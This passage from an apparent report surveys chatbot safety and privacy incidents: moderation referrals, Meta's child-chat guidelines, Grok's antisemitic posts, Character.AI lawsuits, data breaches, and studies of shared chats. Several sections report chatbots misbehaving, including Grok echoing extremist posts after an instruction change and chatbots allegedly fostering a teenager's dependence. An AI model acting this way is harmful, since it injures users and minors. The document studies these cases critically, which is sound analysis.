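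Wrongful reports are hard to avoid because serious plots are rare among violent conversations. Looser criteria lead to more reports, and reviewers read more innocent people's conversations. Users who know this may stop confiding violent thoughts they would never act on, and lose whatever help the chatbot could have given them. In 2025, OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not reporting self-harm cases to the police.

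Other companies make similar decisions with less explanation. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic voluntarily reported a Claude user to the police. One of the users had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report, whereas OpenAI's criteria are public, though vague.

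OpenAI's October announcement also included limits on what the model will write. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and it will be able to end a conversation in which someone keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person. These limits intrude less on privacy than referrals do, because refusing to answer doesn't expose anyone's conversation to a reviewer. They will mainly hurt students and others with legitimate questions. A 17-year-old who shows no sign of violent intent may still be denied practical details about weapons.

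### Permitted by the rules: Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were allowed to write. It ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. One passage allowed the chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

Such a conversation could take place without any filter failing. Annotators who followed the document would have labelled it as permitted, a classifier trained on their labels would have let it through, and a test based on the same rules would have counted that as correct. Accuracy figures measure how well a filter follows a policy, not whether the policy is good.

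Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman said that the passages about children were wrong and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the approval of the text by several departments, though the guidelines stated that they did not necessarily describe ideal replies. The guidelines show what Meta's staff were prepared to accept, but not how often its chatbots had such conversations.

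Two weeks after the report, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In October it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters while it built a new version. These successive changes suggest that Meta did not think the first ones were enough, though it may also have been responding to lawsuits. In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement over teenagers' use of social media. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI two months later with many similar claims.

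Reuters could report on Meta's rules only because someone leaked them. If companies published such rules, outsiders could object sooner. Companies worry that publication would also help people evade the rules, but that is a weak reason to hide what the rules permit, because people only need to evade prohibitions.

### Broken by a product change: Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who mention it on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. The posts were public, so their content is not in dispute, but why Grok wrote them is still an open question.

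xAI apologised on July 12 and gave an unusually specific explanation. It said that an update late on July 7 had changed the code that passes instructions to the bot, and that the language model itself was not at fault. The update had brought back some old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. As a result, Grok imitated extremist posts instead of rejecting them. The faulty code was active for 16 hours. xAI identified the instructions responsible by removing them one at a time and observing the effect.

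xAI's explanation is plausible, because a model that continues text readily adopts the style of what it has just read, and an instruction to match the tone makes this more likely. But outsiders could not repeat xAI's experiments on the live system. Many suspected that the cause was a different line, added a few days earlier to the instructions xAI publishes, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI deleted that line on the day of the posts. The company also does not explain why no output filter stopped praise of Hitler, which even a crude word list could have held for review.

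xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. There is reason to doubt that such promises are enough. In May 2025 Grok had repeatedly raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. It promised then to review such changes before they took effect and to have staff monitor the bot around the clock. Less than two months later, another change caused a worse failure, and the bot ran for most of a day before xAI switched off its replies. Early in 2026 regulators in several countries investigated Grok again, this time over sexualised images of real people. That involved a different feature, which a review of text instructions would not have covered.

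Other deployers face the same risk. A filter and model that pass every test in June may fail in July because someone edited a few sentences of the instructions. The only protection is to rerun the tests after each change, before it reaches the public.

### Unfit for the audience: Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, many of them designed by other users. It used to accept users as young as 13. In October 2024 Megan Garcia filed a lawsuit in Florida against the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that one of the chatbots had drawn him into an intense romantic attachment and that the service had not responded properly when he wrote about suicide. Two families in Texas sued that December. One alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for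 children who kill their parents.

An adult customer may want a companion chatbot that stays in character and returns their affection, but the plaintiffs in these cases object to offering one to children at all. A content filter can remove explicit passages, but a 14-year-old can still become dependent on a chatbot whose individual messages are all harmless.

In May 2025 the judge in the Florida case let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected, at that stage, the company's argument that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to the death of Garcia's son. The free speech ruling has probably had more influence than the settlement, because it encouraged later plaintiffs to treat a chatbot as a product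 that can be defective.

Character.AI first responded by adding a message directing users to a suicide hotline, building a separate model for under-18s and offering parents a summary of their children's activity. In October 2025 it announced that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s. ABC7 News reported this decision in the same week as OpenAI's figures on suicide. Removing a popular feature for a whole age group suggests that the company did not think its earlier measures had solved the problem.

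The ban is only as effective as the company's age checks, which teenagers have an obvious reason to evade. Some who lose access may move to services with fewer safeguards, as AI Dungeon's players did after the 2021 filter. The ban also takes away a service that many teenagers used harmlessly to write stories or practise conversations. Its supporters can reply that a company should have to show that a service is safe before offering it to children.

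### Why incident databases cannot give failure rates

Collections such as the AI Incident Database bring cases like these together, but counting their entries does not show which companies have higher failure rates. Calculating those rates would require the total number of failures and the number of conversations in which they could have happened, and the databases contain neither figure.

If one service has 20 recorded incidents in a billion conversations and another has 5 in ten million, the first has four times as many incidents, but the second has 25 times as many per conversation. Companies rarely publish conversation counts in a form that allows this calculation, and even less often publish how many conversations involve minors or self-harm.

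The count of failures is also incomplete, and some failures are more likely to be missed than others. Most conversations are private, so a harmful one usually becomes known only if the user complains or dies, or if someone leaks it. Grok's failure was public within minutes because it happened on a social network. OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account stayed unknown for about eight months and would probably have remained so without the shooting. Journalists also write more about famous companies, and a widely reported lawsuit prompts other families to look through old conversations. A rise in entries after August 2025 could therefore reflect more attention, more harm or both.

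Even a simple count of cases is uncertain. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. Someone could count the lawsuits as eight incidents, one, or none until a court rules. Entries also mix allegations with admissions, and the editors must decide whom to name as responsible, as they did when they blamed AI Dungeon's players.

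Deployers can still use a database to learn that a type of failure exists and then test for it. To estimate how often it happens, a company would have to draw a random sample of its own conversations and have people check them, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or the error rate of its age estimates.

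## Breach reports: how stored conversations were exposed

Companies can expose stored conversations through errors that have little to do with language models. In the best-documented breaches since 2023, a developer typically left a database without a password, or a program skipped a check that an online shop would also need. These errors do more harm at a chatbot company because its database may contain messages about an illness, a marriage or thoughts of suicide, while a shop's holds addresses and purchases.

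Most breach reports come from the people who found the fault. Many work for firms that sell security products and benefit when a breach looks large. The affected company has the opposite incentive. The two sides usually agree on the cause, but they can rarely establish whether anyone else took the data.

### Storage open to anyone

Chatbot apps usually keep conversations in a database they reach over the internet. In AI Dungeon, the app sent each request to Latitude's server, which should have checked whether the player was allowed to see the story. Many developers instead use a ready-made service such as Google's Firebase, which lets an app read the database directly. The developer writes rules for which users may read which records. If those rules are too loose, Firebase will return users' conversations to anyone who requests them.

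Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, exposed its users' stored conversations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that an independent researcher, Harry, had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, or about 12 messages each. Each user's file held their complete chat history, the time of each chat and the name they had given the chatbot. Some users had written about suicide or illegal drugs. Harry is the only source for these totals. He extracted a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users, so, like the researcher in the AI Dungeon case, he then had a large collection of strangers' private writing.

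Harry alerted Codeway, the Turkish company behind the app, on January 20, 2026, and it reportedly fixed the fault in all its apps within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) noted that the fault had also exposed data from users of Codeway's other apps. James Wickett, who runs a security company, told Hackread that the fault was a "familiar backend misconfiguration" and that the sensitivity of the data made it far more dangerous.

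The reports describe the missing check differently. According to Hackread, Codeway had set the rules to public, so nobody needed a password. 404 Media describes a database that only "authenticated" users could read, but adds that Firebase's default settings make it easy for anyone to become one. In that case, the database would have required a login but not checked whether the records belonged to the logged-in user. Developers can easily overlook this second error because an app with a login looks protected.

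A similar error exposed children's conversations with a toy. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that security researchers found more than 50,000 chat logs on a web portal run by the toy company Bondu. Anyone with a Gmail account could read them, as the portal apparently did not check whether the account holder had any connection with the child.

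Conversations can also leak from logs, the records that servers keep of their activity. Engineers search these logs to find faults and may forget that they contain users' text. The companies DeepSeek and Vyro AI left databases of such logs open to the internet.

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. That month the security firm Wiz found one of its databases "within minutes" of starting to look, Fortune (2025) reported. The database had no password, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. According to CPO Magazine, it held more than a million log entries, including chat history in plain text and API keys, secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service. The entries went back only to January 6, so they probably exposed few older conversations.

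An open database belonging to Vyro AI, which makes the app ImagineArt and two chatbots, held 116 GB of logs covering between two and seven days, according to Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025). The logs contained what users had typed and access tokens, which keep a user logged in between visits.

Vyro deleted logs after a few days, but outsiders could still have collected conversations over a longer period. Search engines that list internet-connected devices had included the database since mid-February 2025, months before the researcher's findings appeared. A visitor who returned every few days could have built a continuous record. Anyone who copied a user's token could also have entered that user's account while the token was valid and read older conversations saved there.

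302.ai, a router that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, made a similar mistake with a storage bucket, an online folder for files of any kind. In October 2026, researchers at the security news site Cybernews found one of the company's buckets publicly accessible on Microsoft's cloud. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs and more than 26,000 compressed archives of conversation data. Some users had typed in their dates of birth and home addresses. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company.

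The headline figure of 22.7 terabytes is a poor guide to the loss of privacy, because images, video and audio took up about 98% of the space. Chat logs made up less than 1% of the files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, reported over 18 million files, but Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, agrees with the lower total of 17.6 million. Neither file count shows how many people were affected.

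Several of the 302.ai logs came from a well-known sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The manufacturer's customers had presumably never heard of 302.ai. The fault at the router would have exposed these conversations even if the manufacturer had secured its own systems perfectly.

Closing open storage usually takes only a change of settings, but some companies are slow to do it. WotNot, a startup that provides a chatbot builder, left a storage bucket of 346,381 files open for more than two months after researchers first alerted it, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online*. The files included passports and medical records. Anyone who had already found the bucket could have kept downloading new files during those months.

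### The ChatGPT cache fault of March 2023

In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT's caching system exposed some users' data to other users. OpenAI used a program called Redis to keep temporary copies of user information, so that its servers didn't have to look it up in the main database each time. The company traced the bug to the open-source software that connected its servers to Redis.

That software sent requests for different users over shared connections and matched each reply to a request by its place in the queue. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue and went to the next request, which could be for a different user. Usually the data was of the wrong type and caused an error. Occasionally it was of the expected type, and ChatGPT displayed it as the current user's own because nothing checked whose it was.

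On March 20, OpenAI made a change that caused a surge in cancelled requests, which made it more likely that users would be shown other users' data. Some users saw the titles of another active user's conversations, and OpenAI thought they might also have seen the first message of a new conversation. The company took ChatGPT offline and sent the Redis developers a fix.

OpenAI then found that the bug might also have revealed payment information, such as billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Leaked Some Payment Data, Blames Open-Source Bug* quotes OpenAI's estimate that this affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. BestHub's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT Users’ Data* shortens this to about 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus users, which would be a larger group.

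The cache fault revealed much less of each conversation than an open database would. It would also have been hard for a thief to exploit, since the leftover data could belong to anyone using ChatGPT at the time. But strangers did see other people's chat titles, whereas reports on open databases usually establish only that strangers could have read the conversations.

### Hostile code in a shared ChatGPT page

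A flaw in ChatGPT that OpenAI fixed in October 2026 would have let an attacker target a specific user. ChatGPT users can share a conversation through a public link, and an attacker could have hidden code in a shared conversation. If a signed-in user had opened the link, the code would have run with that user's access to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's own page can request a user's conversations from the server, which sends them because the user is logged in. A stranger's code could do the same if it ran as part of that page. Websites normally prevent this by isolating code they don't trust. ChatGPT can display small web pages inside a conversation, so it puts them in a separate frame that cannot read the page around it.

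*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Parameter got around this isolation. The frame worked as intended, but a graph-drawing tool that ChatGPT loaded accepted messages from the frame without checking the sender. Those messages could contain web code, which the main page then treated as its own. Each feature looked harmless by itself, so testing the security of each one separately might well have missed the problem.

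In a test between separate accounts, the researchers' code listed the victim's conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to an outside server. Goyal writes that the code could essentially have taken over the account. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that the attack worked most reliably when the victim opened the link and then clicked a preview button, although a later version only required opening the link.

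Parameter reported the flaw on October 18. OpenAI placed it in its most serious category and fixed it within eight days. It paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considered a bit cheap for such a serious flaw. The size of the payment matters because people who find flaws can sometimes sell them to criminals instead of reporting them.

The requests in this attack came from the victim's own browser with a valid login, so neither better access control on the server nor encryption of stored conversations would have stopped it. The flaw exposed conversations that the victim had never shared with anyone, unlike the cases in which search engines listed chats that people had shared.

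### Anthropic's business software

Attackers can also enter an AI company through the ordinary software its staff use. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for security faults. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited sales, personnel and IT software made by other companies, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

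Third-party software like this often has permission to read a company's internal data, so a fault in it can expose that data even if the company's own programs are secure. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the software or the specific faults, so outsiders cannot tell which check was missing.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said these did not contain customers' messages to Claude or its replies. The systems did contain some customers' business contact details and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. If Anthropic is right, storing conversations separately from its office systems prevented a much worse breach.

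Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside tools. If so, the 12-hour figure leaves out the unsuccessful attempts and makes Anthropic look easier to break into than it was. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not fully disclosing what it did. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible.

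If Cathedral did leave out some of its activity, Anthropic has to rely on its own records to show that nobody accessed conversations. Those records have some value. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it, and that Anthropic had cut off access the same day. The word "some" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest.

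### Evidence of theft

Only the cache fault is known to have shown users' data to people who were not testing security. In the other cases, the evidence that no data was stolen is weaker than "nobody found signs of theft" suggests.

| Incident | How long the data was exposed | Evidence that others obtained it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat & Ask AI | Unknown, possibly a long time | None known, but hard to rule out | Hackread |
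| Vyro AI | Apparently months, from mid-February 2025 | None reported | Malwarebytes |
| 302.ai | Unknown | Researchers found none | Tech Times UK |
| DeepSeek | Unknown; logs began on January 6, 2025 | No clear sign | CPO Magazine |
| ChatGPT cache fault | Nine hours for payment details | Other users saw chat titles | Slashdot |
| ChatGPT shared-page flaw | Unknown | Parameter reported no real-world use | The Hacker News |
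| Anthropic's business systems | Unknown | None beyond Cathedral, according to Anthropic | Tangermann |

Copying a database leaves the original unchanged, so a company that does not log access may never learn that its data was stolen. Wiz found DeepSeek's database with a standard scan of the company's public web addresses, and CPO Magazine considered it very possible that someone else had found it earlier. Anthropic's statement deserves more weight because the company's monitoring detected at least part of an intrusion.

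The published cases probably also overstate the share of breaches that open storage causes. Researchers can scan many apps for an open database, but they cannot easily detect a criminal using a stolen password or an employee copying files. They also tend to contact the company first, so the public usually learns about a fault and its repair together, while thieves have reason to keep quiet. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an experiment in which outsiders used fake credentials that the security firm Dragos had planted in prompts, so at least some prompt text does reach people who exploit it.

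Harry's app scans give a better estimate of how common a particular fault is than any list of incidents. After finding the Codeway fault, he built a tool to look for it in other apps. Malwarebytes and Hackread both report that 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he scanned had the same Firebase fault and together exposed tens of millions of files.

Intelligibberish's *Chat & Ask AI Leaked 300 Million Messages From 25 Million Users* (2026), a weaker source, gives a much larger total of 406 million exposed files and records across nearly 200 AI apps. The figure comes from Firehound, the public registry where Harry lists affected apps. The two totals may be compatible, because the larger one covers several kinds of fault, including secret keys left inside apps, and counts database records as well as files. If the larger total includes the 300 million messages from Chat & Ask AI, that app accounts for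 almost three-quarters of it. Harry also removes apps from the registry once their developers confirm a repair, so its contents change over time.

Finding a fault in half of the apps scanned is alarming, but it does not show that half of all chatbot apps expose conversations. The reports do not explain how Harry chose the 200 apps, and a sample weighted towards small developers could have a higher rate than the whole market. Firehound also lists photo animators and fitness coaches, which may hold few conversations or none. Apple or Google could produce a much better estimate by running a similar automated scan on every chatbot in its app store.

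## Studies of conversations made public by sharing features

Share buttons can expose conversations without any fault in the software. Researchers have used the resulting public pages to study how much people reveal to chatbots. Companies and their critics disagree about whether users knew what they were publishing.

### How a share link becomes a public page

When a user shares a chat, the service copies the conversation as it stands and puts the copy at its own web address. Horne (2026), in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, explains that anyone with a Claude link can open the copy but cannot see the rest of the account. The page requires no login, so its only protection is an address that nobody could guess, and that protection ends once the address appears somewhere public.

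According to Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’*, a search engine usually learns of a new page when the site's owner submits the address, often in a list called a site map, or when a page it already knows links to it. A user who posts a share link on a forum can therefore put the chat into search results without meaning to. The company can prevent this with a "noindex" tag, an instruction in the page for search engines to leave it out of their results. Google says it always respects such instructions.

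Web archives are another way to find shared conversations. The Internet Archive saves copies of web pages, and anyone can search its records for addresses that begin with the same text, so someone who knows how a chatbot's share links begin can collect thousands of them without guessing any.

Google can drop a shared chat from its search results, but only the site's owner can take the page offline, and other search engines may still list it (MediaPost, *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*). In July 2026, Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, found that many Claude chats still opened for anyone with the link after they had vanished from Google's results. People had also saved and circulated many of these chats, and disabling a link does not remove those copies.

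### What users saw when they shared

Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public "discover" feed. Chats were private by default, but a share button let users post them to the feed. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites a PCMag report that the button did not indicate where the post would appear, so users found out only afterwards. One user added "keep this private" to posts that were already public. People logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts, and 404 Media's *Meta invents new way to humiliate users* reports that almost all of the chats could easily be connected to real people.

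In June, Meta added a warning that posts "are public and visible to everyone". The warning seemed to appear only the first time a user posted, according to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*. By August, users could choose between posting to the public feed "so anyone can see it" and creating a link for specific people.

After creating a link to a chat, ChatGPT users could tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". The box was empty by default, and smaller text under it read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the option around the start of August 2025, after Fast Company found thousands of chats in Google's results. In a statement quoted in full in Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*, OpenAI stressed that users had to take two deliberate steps, but conceded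 that the feature gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. The share button created a page that xAI left open to search engines, without giving users a choice or warning them that the chat could become public. Some users may have pressed the button only to email themselves a copy. The chats included medical questions and at least one password.

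The same article reports just over 4,500 indexed ChatGPT chats. The gap is consistent with the difference in design, since ChatGPT users had to opt in. But nobody has published how many chats each service's users shared, and the ChatGPT count is uncertain, because Nolan's 2026 article reports almost 100,000.

Google had already stopped chats with its Bard chatbot from appearing in search results in 2023, which gave other companies an example of the risk. In 2025 Forbes found Claude chats in search results, and Anthropic replied that it blocked search engines from crawling its site. In July 2026 Reddit users found Claude chats on Google again. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reported at least 200. Users had read that "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat, but had seen no clear warning about search engines.

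Anthropic then appears to have blocked the pages from search results. On the Monday after the discovery, Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that searches no longer turned up conversations but still turned up shared "artifacts", the documents and small apps that people make with Claude. One artifact described how to conduct a clinical trial.

### Private data in 100,000 shared chats

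Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, measured how often shared chats contain private data. In August 2025 they gathered links to shared ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot chats from web archives and search engines. They found 123,961 links, downloaded 102,627 conversations and analysed 100,342, of which 87% came from ChatGPT. They kept only the users' text, because a chatbot's reply may contain made-up names and addresses.

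Detection had two stages. A program first searched for text with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers, and replaced each item with a placeholder. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, then used a list of 44 kinds of private data to look for details without a fixed format, such as an illness or an employer, and for combinations that could identify someone. It also rated each finding by how sensitive the information was, how easily it identified a person, and whether the user had revealed an actual value. For example, asking how social security numbers are formatted counted as less serious than typing one.

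The system found private data in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. The rate was 7.0% for ChatGPT, 9.8% for Gemini and 36.8% for Copilot, so the overall figure mainly reflects ChatGPT. The reason for Copilot's high rate is unclear. Its users may share more work documents, or the archived Copilot chats may be unusual.

The table shows the main types of private data among the 9,623 findings.

| Type of data | Findings | Findings per 1,000 conversations |
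|---|---|---|
| Location, mostly addresses | 3,485 | 34.7 |
| Personal profile, such as names and jobs | 2,217 | 22.1 |
| Official or account identifiers | 1,030 | 10.3 |
| Contact details | 829 | 8.3 |
| Financial data | 447 | 4.5 |
| Health data | 327 | 3.3 |
| Passwords, access keys and similar secrets | 250 | 2.5 |

The system rated about three-quarters of the findings as low risk. These were typically single details that would not identify anyone by themselves. It rated 1,984 findings as high risk and 247 as critical. The critical findings included working credentials, financial account details and health information about identifiable people.

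To measure the system's errors, three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations. By their majority verdict, 83% of the conversations the system flagged contained private data, and the system flagged 69% of all the conversations that contained such data. It flagged location data in 24 conversations, compared with an average of about 12 for the experts, often because it treated the name of a city as private. It flagged profile data in 40, compared with the experts' 68, because it missed many jobs and employers. Location may therefore rank first in the table because of the method used.

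The error rates also cast doubt on the 8.1% figure. The experts found private data in 31 of the 117 conversations that the system had passed as clean. If that rate held for the whole collection, about 31% of the conversations would contain private data. The system also wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 conversations that the experts considered clean. That rate can't hold for the whole collection, because the system flagged only 8.1% of it. The 200 conversations were evidently not typical of the rest, so they can't be used to correct the overall rate, though they do show what kinds of mistakes the system makes.

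The count did not include all private data. During the manual check, the researchers found uploaded CVs and medical prescriptions, which the system did not read. They also saw chatbots reveal private details in their replies, sometimes because they remembered an earlier conversation. A user who checks only their own messages before sharing a chat could easily miss these details.

Longer conversations contained private data more often. Among about 2,000 very long ones, 20% did, and 60% of the instances found were in the last quarter of the user's messages. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as they grow comfortable with a chatbot, but acknowledge that the task could explain the pattern equally well. For example, someone writing a job application may discuss the wording first and add a name and address at the end. A longer text also has more room for private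 details.

### How shared chats compare with other samples

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude through the Internet Archive for *ShareChat*. They studied how people use the services and did not count private data. Their collection includes 102,740 ChatGPT conversations, and Mollaeefar and colleagues found 102,683 ChatGPT addresses by a similar method. The two studies probably share many conversations, so they should not count as independent samples.

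Mollaeefar and colleagues analyzed the conversations on their own machines, withheld the details of how they had found the links, and promised to delete the conversations after publication. Yan and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, then published the conversations for other researchers. A year after OpenAI withdrew its search option, anyone could still download a version with 129,584 conversations, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used. Deleting a share link now does not remove the conversation from that dataset.

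WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Anthropic used to set filter thresholds, came from people who received free access in return for letting their chats be released. Its conversations averaged 1.6 turns, compared with 5.3 for the ChatGPT conversations in *ShareChat*. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat and 2.8% of those in ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations. People who wanted free, anonymous access seem to have used ChatGPT for different things than people who had something to show others.

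Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found in *Trust No Bot* that WildChat's users disclosed identifiable details about themselves and other people, even though the users had agreed to have their chats published. Private data in a shared chat is therefore weak evidence that the interface misled the person who shared it. Even if the share button was clear, the other people mentioned in the chat did not agree to its publication.

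### Whether users chose to publish

The companies' defence begins with the fact, accepted by critics, that a share link exists only because a user asked for it. By contrast, *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examines data that tracking scripts collect on some chatbot sites without such a request. Meta described posting to its feed as a multi-step process with some deliberate friction. Anthropic said in 2026 that people who share a conversation "are making that content publicly accessible".

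The on-screen wording best supports this defence for ChatGPT, where users had to tick a box next to a sentence about web searches, though the sentence did not mention archives. It gives the least support for Grok, whose users saw nothing about search engines. Claude's phrase "anyone with the link" was literally true, but a user could reasonably take it to mean anyone to whom they sent the link. Meta's early button does not support the defence either, but its August wording would be hard to misread.

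Clear wording may still not be enough. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, argues that "discoverable" is jargon and that ChatGPT's users had to understand that a page can be public yet hard to find. Many people also click through any box that stands between them and their goal. Willison thinks users might have assumed the option could not mean putting a private chat on Google, because so few people would want that. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, asked Meta to use familiar sharing icons and notify people who had already posted.

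Direct evidence that users misunderstood sharing features comes from only a few people. Forbes contacted two people whose Grok chats appeared on Google, and neither had known. In 2025 it also spoke to a Claude user who denied having posted the chat online, although Anthropic had said that Claude chats became searchable only when users posted the links. Both accounts could be true if someone who received the link posted it. Google said that site owners control whether search engines list their pages. Anthropic's block in 2026 suggests that the company could have prevented the exposure regardless of how the links spread.

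Business Insider noticed fewer text conversations in the feed after Meta's June warning. This suggests that some users had not understood the feed, since a warning should have changed little if they all had. But Meta may also have changed what the feed displayed, and the bad publicity could have discouraged people from posting.

User studies have only partly addressed whether people understand who can see the chats they share. Interviewers for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) asked users of ChatGPT's share links who they thought could see the content. Interviews can reveal a misunderstanding but cannot measure how common it is. Mollaeefar and colleagues cite a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in which more than 80% regarded chat data as sensitive. This makes it less likely that large numbers of users published their chats deliberately, but it does not test any particular sharing screen.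 A better test would show each company's sharing screen to a large group of users and ask them who could find the page.

### Why shared chats cannot stand in for private ones

Users pick which conversations to share, and the archives capture only some of those. A person might share a draft contract with a colleague but not a conversation about their marriage. The archives also mix chats that people posted on social media with chats meant for one recipient, and researchers usually cannot tell them apart.

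Mollaeefar and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, arguing that users considered these chats suitable for public sharing and that private ones might contain more. This argument is hard to reconcile with their view that many users did not understand what sharing meant. Private chats could well contain more about health and relationships but fewer names and email addresses, since people often share documents written for someone else. Only the companies that store private chats have the data to check this.

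## Experiments that trace where a prompt goes

Because researchers can't read strangers' private chats, two teams in 2026 wrote their own, sent them through text-generation services and checked where the text went. One team examined the user's browser, where tracking scripts run alongside the chat. The other followed prompts to the companies that forward the text and run the models. In both experiments, text reached outsiders even though nobody had pressed a share button.

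### An audit of 42 chatbot sites

In May 2026, researchers at Stony Brook University tested 42 chatbot sites for leaks to third-party trackers. Their paper, *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), covers 25 general-purpose chatbots chosen from popularity rankings, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 17 specialist tools for education, health and law. On a typical general-purpose site, a tester opened an account, asked about the weather in a city, asked for a dentist in a new chat, moved between the two chats and left. The specialist tools received questions suited to their subjects, such as a message to the health tools that described anxiety and asked about medication.

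The researchers recorded what the browser sent and searched it for the exact words of each prompt and the title the site had given the chat. They ignored traffic to the site's own company and to services such as payment processors, which left traffic to firms that analyse visitors' behaviour or sell advertising. Each prompt to a general-purpose chatbot triggered an average of 540 requests, 118 of which went to trackers.

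The researchers counted 21 sites that sent chat titles to trackers and nine that sent the full text of prompts. They seem to have counted iAsk twice in both figures, once as an education tool and once for its wellbeing companion, but only once in the total of 42. If so, the correct figures would be 20 and eight. On two of the sites, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, users talk to fictional characters and the chat title is the character's name, which usually reveals less than a summary of a medical question.

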